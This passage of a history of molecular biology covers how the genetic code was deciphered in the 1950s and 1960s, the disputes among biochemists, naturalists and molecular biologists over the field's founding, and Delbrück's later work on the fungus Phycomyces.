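Gamow founded the RNA Tie Club in 1954, at Watson's suggestion, to work on the code. It had twenty members, one for each amino acid, and each was to have a woollen tie embroidered with an RNA helix. By training, six were physicists: Gamow, Crick, Delbrück, Richard Feynman, Edward Teller and Nicholas Metropolis. Nine were chemists or biochemists, including Chargaff, Doty, Dounce and Yčas. Watson, Sydney Brenner and Harold Gordon were biologists, and the other two were a mathematical biophysicist and an electron microscopist.

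The full club never met. Members visited one another and circulated notes that were too speculative for a journal, including Crick's 1955 note on adaptors. Feynman, Teller and Gamow proposed further codes, all of which were wrong.

### Brenner's proof

Refuting Gamow's diamond code did not rule out overlapping codes in general, because a theorist could always assign the triplets to amino acids differently. There were far too many possible assignments to check. In a 1994 interview on Web of Stories, Brenner recalled a later estimate that checking them all would have needed a computer a million times more powerful than any available, running since Roman times.

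Brenner found an argument against all overlapping triplet codes, regardless of which amino acid each triplet specified. If each triplet starts one base after the last, four bases specify two neighbouring amino acids. ABCD, for example, contains the triplets ABC and BCD. There are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four bases but 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of amino acids, so at least 144 pairs could not occur in any protein. Biochemists had sequenced too little protein to find more than 256 different pairs, but Brenner's statistical analysis of the known pairs already made such a restriction look unlikely.

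In 1957 Brenner proved that the genetic code could not be an overlapping triplet code. In such a code, a triplet ending in CG can be followed only by CGA, CGC, CGG or CGU. An amino acid with one triplet can therefore have at most four different successors, and an amino acid with 13 known successors needs at least four triplets. The same limit applies to the amino acids that come before it. Brenner went through the known sequences by hand and added up the minimum number of triplets that each of the twenty amino acids would need. The total was 70, which is more than the 64 possible triplets.

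The proof assumed that all species use the same code, because Brenner had pooled proteins from many of them. It also did not cover codes in which neighbouring triplets share only one base, since each triplet could then have 16 successors. Experiments on tobacco mosaic virus soon made those codes unlikely too. When researchers altered bases in the virus's RNA with nitrous acid, usually only one amino acid changed. In the rare cases where two changed, they were not neighbours.

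### The code without commas

If the triplets don't overlap, the cell needs a way to find the right ones. The sequence GCAUCAGGA could begin with GCA, CAU or AUC, depending on where reading starts. In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) proposed that only some triplets, which they called sense, can specify amino acids, and that the rest are nonsense. If any two sense triplets stand side by side, both triplets that straddle the join must be nonsense. Adaptors could then attach to the template only in the right places, wherever they first landed.

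This requirement limits the number of sense triplets. AAA cannot be one, because AAAAAA contains AAA in the wrong positions as well as the right ones. The same applies to the other three triplets of identical bases. The remaining 60 fall into sets of three, such as AGU, GUA and UAG, in which each becomes the next when its first base moves to the end. If AGU is sense, AGUAGU contains GUA and UAG in the wrong positions, so both must be nonsense. Each set therefore supplies at most one sense triplet:

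(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

This is only an upper limit. For words of two bases, the same reasoning gives six, but no more than five can coexist. The three theorists therefore had to produce a working set of twenty. One way is to number the bases from 1 to 4 and count a triplet as sense if its middle number is higher than the first and at least as high as the third. There are 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 such triplets. If two of them, *abc* and *def*, are adjacent, *bcd* is nonsense because *c* is not higher than *b*, and *cde* is nonsense because *e* is higher than *d*.

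Scientists admired this code because it could encode exactly twenty amino acids without Gamow's arbitrary swaps, and because it also solved the problem of finding where each triplet begins. Its inventors were more careful, and in the published version of 1957 they called their arguments "too precarious for us to feel much confidence" in the code on theoretical grounds alone. The 1956 note opens with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is much subtler than argument. According to the Wellcome Collection, they made 40 copies of it.

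The 1956 note also mentioned what turned out to be the correct answer, that amino acids might fill the template in order from one end, leaving no gaps. No triplet would then need to be nonsense. The theorists had no evidence for or against this and chose to develop the other idea. *Equivalence classes of circular codes induced by permutation groups* describes how mathematicians extended their code and applied it outside biology to frame synchronisation, the problem of finding where each word begins in a stream of data.

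### One, two and three insertions

Evidence for a fixed starting point came from Cambridge in 1961. Crick did many of the experiments himself, with Brenner, Leslie Barnett and Richard Watts-Tobin, a theoretical physicist. They worked with phage T4 and used the second of Benzer's two rII genes, which the phage needs to grow on strain K.

Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, started from a mutant called FC0, made with the dye proflavin. They believed such dyes add or remove bases rather than replace them. Replacing a base often leaves a gene partly working, but of 126 mutants they made with a similar dye, only six had any function left.

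FC0 sometimes regained the ability to grow on K. In at least 18 cases it did so by acquiring a second mutation near the first, not by reversing the original one. Once separated from the first, the second mutation also destroyed the gene's function. The team then looked for mutations that would compensate for the second kind, and so on, until it had about 80. It labelled FC0 "plus", the mutations that compensated for it "minus", and the mutations that compensated for those "plus".

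An English sentence of three-letter words shows why two defects can cancel. Each X is an added letter.

| Change | How the sentence reads in threes |
|---|---|
| None | THE OLD MAN SAW HIS DOG RUN |
| One letter added | THE XOL DMA NSA WHI SDO GRU N |
| One added, then the W removed | THE XOL DMA NSA HIS DOG RUN |
| Two added | THE XOL DXM ANS AWH ISD OGR UN |
| Three added | THE XOL DXM ANX SAW HIS DOG RUN |

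If the cell reads triplets from a fixed starting point, one added base spoils every triplet after it. Removing a base further along restores the rest of the message, so only the stretch between the two changes stays garbled. Two additions still leave the reading out of step, but a third puts it back in step and leaves the protein one amino acid longer.

The results agreed with this. The team combined two plus or two minus mutations in 14 pairs, and none worked. They predicted that 19 of 28 mixed pairs would work and that the other nine would fail because the shifted reading would run into a triplet the cell could not accept. All 28 predictions were correct. They then made six phages with three mutations of the same sign, and all six grew on K. The choice of region was lucky, because the part of the protein it encodes is not essential and can tolerate an extra amino acid.

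These experiments were also evidence against the code without commas, in which every shifted triplet is nonsense. Under such a code, a plus and a minus mutation some distance apart could never have cancelled each other. Even if the 20 sense triplets were scattered at random among the 64, the chance that ten shifted triplets in a row would all be sense triplets was (20/64)¹⁰, or about one in 100,000. Crick's team concluded that most amino acids probably have more than one triplet.

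One of the six triple mutants was weaker evidence than it seemed. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that researchers sequenced some of the mutants in 1987 and found that FC1, thought to be a missing base, was two added bases. The triple mutant combined FC1 with two single missing bases, so it had no net change and would have worked whether the code used groups of three, four or five. Losick finds better evidence in a double mutant that combined FC1 with one added base, because the gene worked with three added bases.

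The other five triple mutants all include FC0, which nobody has sequenced, and Losick notes that it might have lost two bases. But the 1961 argument does not depend on knowing how many bases each mutation adds. FC0, FC40 and FC38 each produced a working gene when paired with the same minus mutation, so all three must shift the reading by equivalent amounts. One such shift spoils the message and three restore it, so the bases must be read in groups of three or a multiple of three. Crick's team thought groups of six unlikely, because the mutagens would then usually have to add or remove an even number of bases.

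### Messenger RNA and the test tube

In the same year Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson published their evidence for messenger RNA, which carries a gene's sequence to the ribosomes. They grew bacteria on heavy isotopes, infected them with phage, and moved them to ordinary nutrients. RNA made after the infection was found on heavy ribosomes, which the cell must have made before the infection. The phage was using the cell's existing ribosomes rather than building its own. Valášek, Lukeš and Paris (2023), in *Stops making sense*, quote the description of this messenger RNA as "an unstable intermediate". If ribosomes will translate any messenger RNA, an experimenter can give them RNA to translate.

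Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei began the biochemical solution of the genetic code at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Neither had trained as a physicist, and Nirenberg did not belong to the RNA Tie Club. They were looking for a sensitive test for messenger RNA and had no theory of the code to defend.

In *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) described grinding up bacteria with alumina powder and spinning out the debris. They added an enzyme to destroy the DNA, so that the extract could not make new messenger RNA, and incubated the extract until its existing messenger RNA had mostly been used up. The extract still contained ribosomes, transfer RNA and enzymes. They added a source of energy, the amino acids (one of them radioactive) and the RNA they wanted to test, then separated the protein and measured its radioactivity.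 One extract gave 42 counts per minute per milligram of protein with no added RNA and 872 with RNA from tobacco mosaic virus.

They also tried artificial RNA in which every base was uracil, known as poly-U. On 27 May 1961 Matthaei added it to 20 tubes, each with a different radioactive amino acid, according to Sharrer, in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*. Only the protein from the phenylalanine tube was strongly radioactive. The published counts for phenylalanine show how specific the effect was:

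| RNA added | Counts per minute per milligram of protein |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Poly-U | 39,800 |
| Poly-A (all adenine) | 50 |
| Poly-C (all cytosine) | 38 |
| Random mixture of adenine and uracil, 2 to 1 | 53 |
| Poly-U together with poly-A | 60 |

Poly-U raised the count for phenylalanine about 900-fold but had little or no effect on the counts for seventeen other amino acids. The product behaved like a chain of pure phenylalanine, which dissolves in almost nothing except a strong solution of hydrogen bromide in acetic acid. Poly-U had no such effect when mixed with poly-A, which binds to it, and this suggested that the ribosome needs a single strand.

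Nirenberg and Matthaei concluded that one or more uracils code for phenylalanine, but they did not know how many. Later that year, Crick's group supplied the number, three, which made UUU the first known word of the code. The code without commas excluded any triplet of identical bases, so it could not include UUU. Nirenberg announced his and Matthaei's result at a biochemical congress in Moscow, and Crick and colleagues wrote that it "startled" the audience. They predicted that the code might be solved within a year, but it took about five.

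### Completing the table

Poly-C soon gave proline, and poly-A gave lysine. To study other triplets, biochemists made RNA from mixtures of bases, using an enzyme that joins them in random order. If a mixture has three uracils for every cytosine, UUU occurs three times as often as any particular triplet with two uracils and one cytosine. Comparing such ratios with the amounts of each amino acid in the product showed which bases were in a triplet, but not their order.

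In 1964, Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way to determine the order of the bases in a codon. They showed that a piece of RNA only three bases long could make a ribosome hold the matching transfer RNA, along with its amino acid. A filter caught the ribosomes and anything attached to them, while loose transfer RNA passed through. They could therefore label one amino acid radioactively, add a known triplet, and see whether the radioactivity stayed on the filter. GUU, UGU and UUG contain the same bases in different orders, and they made ribosomes hold the transfer RNAs carrying valine, cysteine and leucine respectively.

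Some triplets bound too weakly to give a clear answer. Har Gobind Khorana, a chemist, studied these by making longer RNA with a known repeating sequence. UCUCUC… contains only two triplets, UCU and CUC, which alternate. It produced a chain of alternating serine and leucine, which was also direct chemical evidence that the cell reads an odd number of bases at a time. AAGAAG… produced three chains, one all lysine, one all arginine and one all glutamic acid, because the test-tube system had no fixed starting point on such RNA and ribosomes started reading at any of the three positions in the triplet.

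The National Library of Medicine describes a friendly race between the laboratories of Nirenberg, Khorana, Severo Ochoa, and Crick and Brenner. By 1966 they had essentially completed the table of the genetic code. Sixty-one triplets specify amino acids, and the other three end the protein chain. Leucine, serine and arginine have six triplets each, while methionine and tryptophan have one each.

The Cambridge group's main prediction about shifted reading was confirmed in the same period. If a plus and a minus mutation cancel, the protein should have a string of wrong amino acids between the sites of the two mutations. George Streisinger's group found such a string in a phage enzyme. Okada, Emrich and colleagues called these mutations "frameshift mutations" in *Frameshift Mutations and the Genetic Code*, and biologists still use the term.

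### What theory contributed

Theorists did not match a single triplet to the correct amino acid. Three of their codes produced twenty, the number of amino acids, but all three were wrong. One was based on diamond-shaped pockets in DNA, one on triplets in which the order of the bases didn't matter, and one on comma-free triplets. Agreement with twenty was poor evidence for a code because the theorists had been searching for schemes that would produce that number.

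The theorists were more successful when they asked what the data ruled out. Brenner used sequences that biochemists had already published to rule out a huge class of codes, without guessing which triplet coded for which amino acid. Crick and his colleagues reasoned in a similarly abstract way in the frameshift experiments, but they designed crosses to test their reasoning. Without the triplet result, biochemists would have had to find the length of a code word chemically, which Khorana's alternating RNA later made possible. Theory therefore saved them some time, but they could probably have solved the code without it.

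Much of the vocabulary also came from the theorists. Biologists still use "nonsense" for triplets that end a chain, and call the code "degenerate" because several triplets can have the same meaning. Physicists already used "degenerate" for different states with the same energy. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* credits Gamow with a valuable fresh perspective, but calls his campaign to deduce the cell's machinery from theory "a bit feverish".

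The theorists had assumed that the code follows a principle simple enough to guess. Crick later suggested that it is largely a frozen accident. Once early organisms depended on a set of assignments, changing one would have altered many proteins at once, so the assignments stayed. Brian Hayes notes in *Ode to the Code* that some protozoa, bacteria and parts of cells use slightly different codes, so the accident is not completely frozen. Natural selection may also have improved the code. Either way, its details depend on history, and Delbrück had warned in 1949 that biological facts often do. Zimmer (2025) reports that biologists have now engineered a living microbe that uses fewer triplets than any before it, so organisms do not need all of the code's redundancy.

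Crick did find a successful theoretical explanation in 1966, when most of the table was known and, unlike in the 1950s, there was an observed pattern to explain. Triplets for the same amino acid often differ only in the third base, as UUU and UUC do for phenylalanine. Crick's wobble hypothesis was that the third base pairs less strictly than the first two, so one transfer RNA can read several triplets. He circulated it in a memo to an exchange group on the genetic code, which had more than 1,100 members according to *The prehistory of biology preprints*.

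## Rival sciences and rival accounts of the founding

Biochemists did most of the work of deciphering the genetic code, but according to Olby, many of them felt that molecular biologists minimised or ignored their contributions. Naturalists thought molecular biologists were claiming the whole of biology while leaving its main questions about evolution unanswered. These quarrels were partly about posts and money, and they influenced how the participants later described the founding of the field.

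### The biochemists' complaint

The best-known insult to molecular biology comes from a 1961 dialogue that Chargaff (1977) reprinted in *Voices in the Labyrinth*. In it, an old chemist tells a young molecular biologist that the new science is "essentially the practice of biochemistry without a license". The young man calls this frivolous, but admits that a new name for an old science helps bring in symposia, journals and money.

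Chargaff used his own work to make a serious point about standards. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2004), he was the first biochemist to reorganise his laboratory to test Avery's conclusion about DNA. In 1945 nobody could measure the four bases in a small sample, and even isolating them by the standard methods required 50 grams of nucleic acid. In *How Genetics Got a Chemical Education*, Chargaff (1979) credited his success partly to luck. Other biochemists had just introduced paper chromatography, which separates tiny amounts of similar substances as they travel along damp paper. Good ultraviolet spectrophotometers went on sale in early 1946, and each base absorbs ultraviolet light differently.

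Chargaff's group did not at first find equal amounts of adenine and thymine, or of guanine and cytosine. It released the two larger bases from DNA by one chemical treatment and the two smaller ones by another, which recovered less, so the ratios of large to small bases were wrong. The group noticed the loss by checking the total of the bases against the phosphorus in the sample, since DNA has one phosphorus atom for every base. After it switched to a single treatment for all four bases, the ratios came out close to 1. Chargaff complained that molecular biologists later published sequences without any such check.

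He also objected that they generalised too readily from bacteria and phages to all of life. He was wrong about the genetic material, since all cells use DNA and nearly the same code. He had a stronger case about how cells control their genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists first hoped Jacob and Monod's account of gene switching in bacteria would also explain how embryos develop, but then found many other kinds of control.

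Seymour Cohen, a biochemist who had worked with Chargaff and then on phages, was more concerned about wasted time. In *The Origins of Molecular Biology*, Cohen (1975) pointed out that the three laboratories trying to solve the structure of DNA had either not heard of Chargaff's ratios or ignored them for two years. He asked whether this isolation had led some of the best laboratories to fumble. He added that Alfred Mirsky had reported in 1943 that the larger bases make up half the total, and that he himself had found the same in phage DNA by 1946. These results were less useful than Cohen implied, because they were also consistent with the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which held that all four bases occur in equal amounts. Only separate measurements of all four could refute that hypothesis and suggest which bases pair.

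### The reply about specificity

Molecular biologists answered that research on metabolism had not explained specificity, or why a cell makes one protein and not another. Biochemists had mostly studied how cells break down food, obtain energy and build small molecules. Before 1953, their textbooks covered nucleic acids only in a minor chapter.

When biochemists did consider how cells make proteins, most preferred the multi-enzyme theory. Digestive enzymes cut proteins apart, so perhaps a series of enzymes worked in the opposite direction, each choosing the next amino acid and joining it to the chain. The rival theory was that a template put the amino acids in order. In 1953 the biochemists Peter Campbell and T. S. Work rejected templates, partly because they considered the gene "essentially an abstract idea" and thought it might be a mistake to identify it with any substance. Watson and Crick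 made the opposite error that year by wondering whether a cell needs enzymes to copy DNA. In the theory that emerged, cells use both a template and enzymes to make proteins. Olby points out that Fraenkel-Conrat, Hoagland and Zamecnik, who all helped to establish this theory, had first supported the multi-enzyme theory.

The molecular biologists' reply was fair to biochemistry as a profession but not to several biochemists who had worked directly on specificity. In 1941 the geneticist George Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum exposed the mould *Neurospora* to X-rays, grew the offspring on a rich food, and then looked for strains that could no longer live on a simple food that normal mould can use. Among about 2,000 strains they found three that each needed one added substance, such as vitamin B6. When they crossed the strain that needed vitamin B6 with normal mould, the defect was inherited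 as a change in a single gene. They concluded that genes control particular chemical steps, probably by controlling the enzymes responsible.

Frederick Sanger, a biochemist at Cambridge, showed that a protein has one definite sequence. He attached a coloured chemical label to the end of each insulin chain, broke the chains into short pieces, separated these by chromatography and worked out the order of amino acids in each. He then used overlaps between the pieces to fit them together, and by 1955 he had placed all 51 amino acids. The sequence had no repeating pattern, though many chemists had expected one. Crick's sequence hypothesis would have made little sense without this result. In *Main elements of modern molecular biology*, Brenner lists it first among three things that came together to create the modern subject.

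Paul Zamecnik, a physician in Boston, ground up rat liver and followed radioactive amino acids as the extract built them into protein. This let his group identify which parts of the cell were needed to make protein and led them to transfer RNA. Nirenberg and Matthaei later used the same kind of extract, made from bacteria.

### The naturalists' argument

Crick wrote in 1966 that the ultimate aim of modern biology was to explain all of biology in terms of physics and chemistry. Watson dismissed older biology as a pile of boring facts, according to *The Evangelist of Molecular Biology* in The New Atlantis.

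Watson and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson both became assistant professors in Harvard's biology department in 1956. In the memoir *Naturalist* (1994), Wilson recalled that Watson treated most of the department with contempt and regarded its naturalists as little better than stamp collectors. When Wilson suggested hiring an ecologist, Watson replied that anyone who would do so was out of his mind. Harvard gave Wilson a permanent post first, in 1958, which infuriated Watson. Wilson wrote this more than thirty years later and was hardly neutral, though he also said the rivalry had done him good. It pushed him to make his subject more rigorous, and he and the ecologist Robert MacArthur went on to develop a mathematical theory of how many species an island can support.

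Ernst Mayr, an ornithologist and evolutionary biologist at Harvard, gave a clear reason why molecular answers could not replace evolutionary ones. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961) he asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on 25 August. One answer is that shorter days had prepared the bird to migrate and a cold night triggered its departure. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New England winter, so natural selection has favoured those that leave. Someone could know every molecule involved in the bird's response to day length and still not know why natural selection favoured migration.

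The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1964 that natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a molecular change matters to selection only through its effect on the organism. In an article the same year, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky objected to the idea that all biology except molecular biology was mere bird-watching. The article also includes an early version of his famous remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution.

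Sickle-cell anaemia shows why they were right. Ingram's discovery of the altered amino acid does not explain why such a harmful gene is common in parts of Africa. Researchers established by studying populations that people who inherit a single copy are better protected against malaria. None of the three naturalists wanted biologists to stop studying molecules. Olby quotes Mayr as warning in 1964 against both "anti-analytical holism" and "a purely atomistic reductionism".

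However, the naturalists underestimated how much molecules would reveal about evolution. Biologists who compared protein sequences found evidence that many changes spread by chance rather than because selection favoured them. Neither fossils nor breeding experiments could have provided this evidence.

### Posts and funds

The two sides separated at Harvard in 1967, when the university created a Department of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology and the naturalists stayed in the biology department. Chargaff thought older subjects were generally losing ground and cited botany as one being eliminated. But government money for biology was growing rapidly, so molecular biologists could gain a great deal without taking all of it from others. The Harvard quarrel is famous because of the people involved, and it is weak evidence of what happened at other universities.

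In Britain the dispute was mainly with biochemists. John Kendrew worried that molecular biologists were leaving for the United States, and persuaded the government's science advisers to set up a working group. In its 1968 report, the group asked for new centres of excellence, more money and modernised teaching. Some members of the Biochemical Society were outraged. A committee under Hans Krebs, who had discovered one of the main cycles by which cells obtain energy, replied more calmly. It welcomed the proposals on money and teaching, but said that molecular biologists were only applying to large molecules the methods biochemists had long used on small ones.

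According to Perutz's *John Kendrew*, Kendrew had also helped to found the European Molecular Biology Organisation in 1963 because he thought Europe was falling behind in training young people. Even so, molecular biology had few of the usual marks of a separate discipline. In 1990, Olby found no societies or international congresses devoted to it. Its main journal was the idea of a publisher, Kurt Jacoby of Academic Press, who had to persuade the scientists. Molecular biologists were powerful mainly because they advised governments and directed money towards their own methods.

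### Four accounts by participants

In 1966 Delbrück's friends and former students published *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* for his sixtieth birthday. In one chapter, *Waiting for the Paradox*, Stent (1966) traced the phage group to the meeting of Delbrück and Luria in 1940. He thought physicists had turned to biology mostly because of the "romantic idea" that genes might reveal new laws of physics. He wrote that by 1961 researchers more or less understood how phages reproduce and had found no such laws.

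Stent's account of the physicists' motives fits few people. Olby could identify only two molecular biologists who seem to have shared the hope Stent described, Delbrück and Stent himself, and Stent had trained in physical chemistry rather than physics.

Kendrew (1967) reviewed the volume the next year in *How molecular biology started* and objected that the subject had two roots. The American phage group had studied information, while a British school had studied the three-dimensional structure of large molecules. In his account, the double helix united the two, with Watson representing the first and Crick the second. Kendrew was defending his own tradition, but he was right that counting plaques could not have revealed the double helix. His account still had physicists leading both schools, Delbrück the American and Bragg the British, and gave biochemists little place.

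Stent adopted the division into an informational and a structural school in *That Was the Molecular Biology That Was* (1968). He also divided the field's history into three phases. In the romantic phase, researchers hoped for a paradox. In the dogmatic phase, which began with the double helix, they worked out the consequences of a few bold assumptions. By about 1963 they had entered an academic phase, in which Stent thought only details were left. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, Sydney Brenner remembered the scheme slightly differently, as a change from a heroic period to a classical one in about 1961. Stent expected the subject to decline, but within ten years biologists had learned to cut and join DNA from different species and had found that animal genes are often split into separate pieces.

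Cohen made the case for a third, biochemical school in his 1975 review of Olby's book *The Path to the Double Helix*. He argued that biochemical research on phages had prepared Watson and many others to accept DNA as the genetic material. He also answered Olby's question of why Chargaff, who knew the base ratios, had not found the double helix. Nobody can calculate bond angles from the amounts of the bases, and much of Olby's own book was evidence that finding the structure required X-rays and models. This is a good defence of Chargaff, but it also means that biochemistry alone would not have produced the structure.

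*Reconceiving the Gene* offers a less partisan description, in which molecular biology differs from biochemistry because it combined biochemistry with genetics. That description fits Benzer, Beadle and the solution of the genetic code, but it does not obviously include the crystallographers.

### What historians added

Professional historians asked why the participants told these stories. Pnina Abir-Am treated such accounts as myths of origin that helped a new discipline justify itself. A birthday volume, for instance, honours a leader and shows who belonged to the group. She also described the physicists' move into biology as a kind of imperialism, in which members of a prestigious science used their instruments to take over a less prestigious one. In her view, the successes had come from biological thinking rather than the instruments. Olby agreed that status mattered, but was not convinced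 that the physicists' programme had lacked biological thinking.

Evelyn Fox Keller emphasised that biologists could use the authority of physics even when physicists had contributed little to the research. They could adopt physicists' confident language, describe their aims as a search for simple fundamental units, and mention famous physicists such as Bohr and Schrödinger. If she was right, the origin stories exaggerate physicists' role because biologists had something to gain by exaggerating it.

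Lily Kay shifted the focus from Cambridge to Caltech, where Pauling, Beadle and Delbrück all worked with Rockefeller Foundation support. Her account is a useful corrective to histories that present earlier work as leading straight to the double helix, because for most of this period Caltech's researchers and patrons were far more interested in proteins than in DNA. But it explains less about the decisive results on DNA structure and the genetic code, which came from Cambridge, London and Maryland.

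### How much depended on physicists

One way to test these accounts is to list the decisive results and ask who obtained them, and by what methods.

| Result | Leading researchers and their training | Origin of the main methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1941: genes control particular chemical steps | Beadle (genetics), Tatum (biochemistry) | Genetics and biochemistry; X-rays from physics |
| 1943: bacteria become resistant to phage by mutation | Luria (medicine), Delbrück (physics) | Bacteriology and statistics |
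| 1944 and 1952: DNA carries heredity | Avery, MacLeod, McCarty (all medicine); Hershey (chemistry and bacteriology), Chase (biology) | Bacteriology and biochemistry; radioactive labels from physics |
| 1950: the bases occur in matching amounts | Chargaff (chemistry) | Chromatography from biochemistry; spectrophotometry from physics |
| 1951–55: the sequence of insulin | Sanger (biochemistry) | Biochemistry |
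| 1953: the double helix | Watson (biology), Crick (physics), Franklin (physical chemistry), Wilkins (physics) | X-ray diffraction from physics; model building from chemistry |
| 1954–61: a map of mutations within a gene | Benzer (physics) | Phage genetics |
| 1950s: protein made in cell extracts, and transfer RNA | Zamecnik, Hoagland (both medicine) | Biochemistry; radioactive labels from physics |
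| 1957–59: the first protein structures | Kendrew, Perutz (both chemistry) | X-ray diffraction from physics; heavy-atom compounds from chemistry |
| 1958: the strands of DNA separate in copying | Meselson (chemistry), Stahl (biology) | Physical chemistry; heavy isotopes from physics |
| 1961: how bacteria switch genes on and off | Jacob (medicine, then biology), Monod (biology) | Bacterial genetics and biochemistry |
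| 1961: the code is read in threes | Crick (physics), Brenner (medicine and biology) | Phage genetics |
| 1961: the first word of the code | Nirenberg (zoology and biochemistry), Matthaei (botany) | Biochemistry; radioactive labels from physics |

Four of the 27 people trained as physicists, and they had a part in four of the 13 results. Researchers used tools from physics in eight of the results, but only the double helix involved both physicists and those tools. For the other three results, the physicists worked with bacteria and phages, using methods that bacteriologists and geneticists had developed. Meanwhile, chemists, biologists and physicians were using X-rays and isotopes.

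This is strong evidence against the claim that physicists founded molecular biology by bringing their instruments to it. It fits better with the idea that physics made two largely separate contributions, tools that anyone could learn to use and a few people who were good at designing decisive experiments.

The totals depend on which results count as decisive. Leaving out insulin and adding target theory would raise the physicists' share. The table also names only leading researchers, so it omits Leslie Barnett, Mary Stephenson and Vernon Ingram, among others. A person's first degree is also a crude measure. Delbrück had studied phages for about five years by the time of the fluctuation test, and Luria, listed under medicine, had deliberately learned some physics.

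A list of results would leave out some of the physicists' influence. Bragg kept the protein work going, Delbrück's summer course trained many of the people who did later experiments, and Schrödinger's book persuaded some readers to enter the field. A list also can't show what would have happened without a particular person. Chargaff believed that what one scientist does today, another could do tomorrow. That is plausible for the base ratios, which other chemists could have measured once they had chromatography, but it is harder to say who else would have thought of Benzer's map.

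The table also leaves out failures. Gamow, Feynman and Teller all proposed genetic codes that were wrong, and other physicists tried biology without making a lasting contribution. Without knowing how many physicists failed, nobody can say whether those who began studying the gene were more likely to succeed than biochemists who did so.

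## Delbrück's later work and later migrations of physicists

Physicists kept moving into biology after biochemists had finished deciphering the genetic code. By then Delbrück had started again with a new organism, but his second attempt produced much less than his first. He brought the same habits to both, so comparing them helps show what else success depended on.

### Delbrück's taste in problems

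Delbrück told Harding in an interview that he hoped to find something simple behind a complicated subject, as Mendel had found simple algebra in heredity. He said that the paradox he is remembered for seeking was not the main attraction. His hope for simplicity also shaped how he judged results. Hayes quotes a recollection of seminars held several times a week in 1949, at which Delbrück insisted that the results fit "some form of pretty hypothesis".

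Delbrück did not always recognise simplicity when someone else proposed it. He told Harding that he had not been prepared to believe that genes specify proteins by a rule as simple as the genetic code. Like everyone else, he had rejected Gamow's scheme because its chemistry was bad, and he was later surprised by how close its general principle was to the truth.

Delbrück walked out of seminars and thought more people should. He knew of hundreds where the audience stayed to the end and admitted afterwards that they had not understood a word. According to *Delbrück*, a profile that Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* ran after his Nobel Prize, Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who worked with him, saw him more as a critic and a sometimes merciless logician than as a guide.

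Delbrück's best-known rule of method, the "principle of limited sloppiness", began as a joke at a meeting in Oak Ridge. Biologists had just discovered that bacteria and phages damaged by ultraviolet light can recover if then exposed to daylight. Many careful researchers, including Delbrück and Luria, had measured survival after ultraviolet light and missed this because they always kept the lighting the same. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco left their dishes or water baths near a window only some of the time, so their counts varied wildly, and they traced the cause to daylight. Delbrück argued that a very sloppy worker never gets the same result twice, but a slightly sloppy one may change a single condition by accident and notice the effect. Kelner was furious at being called sloppy. Delbrück admitted that the principle was not much use, since nobody can say how much sloppiness is "limited".

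By about 1950, before Hershey and Chase's experiment, Delbrück had become interested in the senses. He felt that phage research was "in good hands", though the field was not crowded and some of its greatest successes were still to come. He never left it completely. He still had phage researchers in his group at Caltech, and in the late 1950s he returned to studying the effects of ultraviolet light on nucleic acids.

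### A fungus that bends towards light

Around 1940 Cornelis van Niel had told Delbrück about bacteria that swim in response to light. They could supposedly detect a 10 per cent difference in brightness, whether the light was dim or a billion times stronger. Delbrück thought that only a very general and simple mechanism could do this. But when Rod Clayton, his first graduate student at Caltech, studied the bacteria, he found that they could do it only over about a hundredfold range of brightness.

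Delbrück studied the fungus *Phycomyces* in the hope that it would help explain the senses, as phage had helped explain heredity. The fungus sends up stalks several centimetres tall and a tenth of a millimetre wide, each with a ball of spores on top. Each stalk is a single cell that grows about 3 millimetres an hour, in a short zone just below the ball. It bends towards light, into the wind and away from nearby objects.

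A stalk bends towards a lamp by growing faster on the side farther from it. In a 1968 article in Engineering and Science, Delbrück explained that the transparent stalk acts as a lens and focuses the light on its far side. In mineral oil, which refracts light more strongly than the stalk does, the stalk spreads the light instead and grows away from the lamp.

A stalk responds to a change in brightness and then returns to its usual rate of growth. In 1956 Delbrück and Werner Reichardt, who had been studying insect vision, proposed that the stalk has a level of adaptation, *A*, which gradually follows the light intensity, *I*:

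d*A*/d*t* = (*I* − *A*)/*b*

The response depends on the ratio *I*/*A*, so doubling the brightness has the same effect in dim light as in bright light. In darkness *A* falls exponentially with time constant *b*, so the stalk takes *b* ln 1,000, or about 7*b*, to become a thousand times more sensitive. Hayes reports that the model influenced research on other senses, but that for *Phycomyces* it proved adequate only for adaptation to the dark at normal intensities.

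The group also searched for the pigment that absorbs the light. The fungus responded best to colours close to those absorbed by beta-carotene, its main pigment. But Martin Heisenberg, at Caltech, isolated mutants with practically no coloured carotenes, and they responded just as well. A colleague ruled out retinal, the pigment of animal eyes. Another spun whole stalks in a centrifuge to separate their contents into layers and found a promising yellow band, which turned out to be an iron-storing protein. By 1981, the year Delbrück died, he and his colleagues had good evidence that the pigment was a flavin, a compound related to vitamin B2. When they replaced the fungus's flavin with an altered one, the colours the fungus responded to shifted correspondingly.

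In 1968 Delbrück still hoped that *Phycomyces* and the human eye used a similar mechanism to cope with their huge ranges of brightness. Cerdá-Olmedo (2001), in *Phycomyces and the biology of light and color*, puts the fungus's range at about ten billionfold, from the light of a single star to direct sunshine. The fungus covers this range with two systems, each suited to different intensities. This is closer to the possibility that worried Delbrück in his 1949 essay, that evolution had combined several mechanisms into something that only looks like a simple law.

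### Why no comparable field grew

More than 100 people attended Delbrück's eight summer workshops on *Phycomyces*. Most of the recruits were physicists, and nobody from the phage group followed him.

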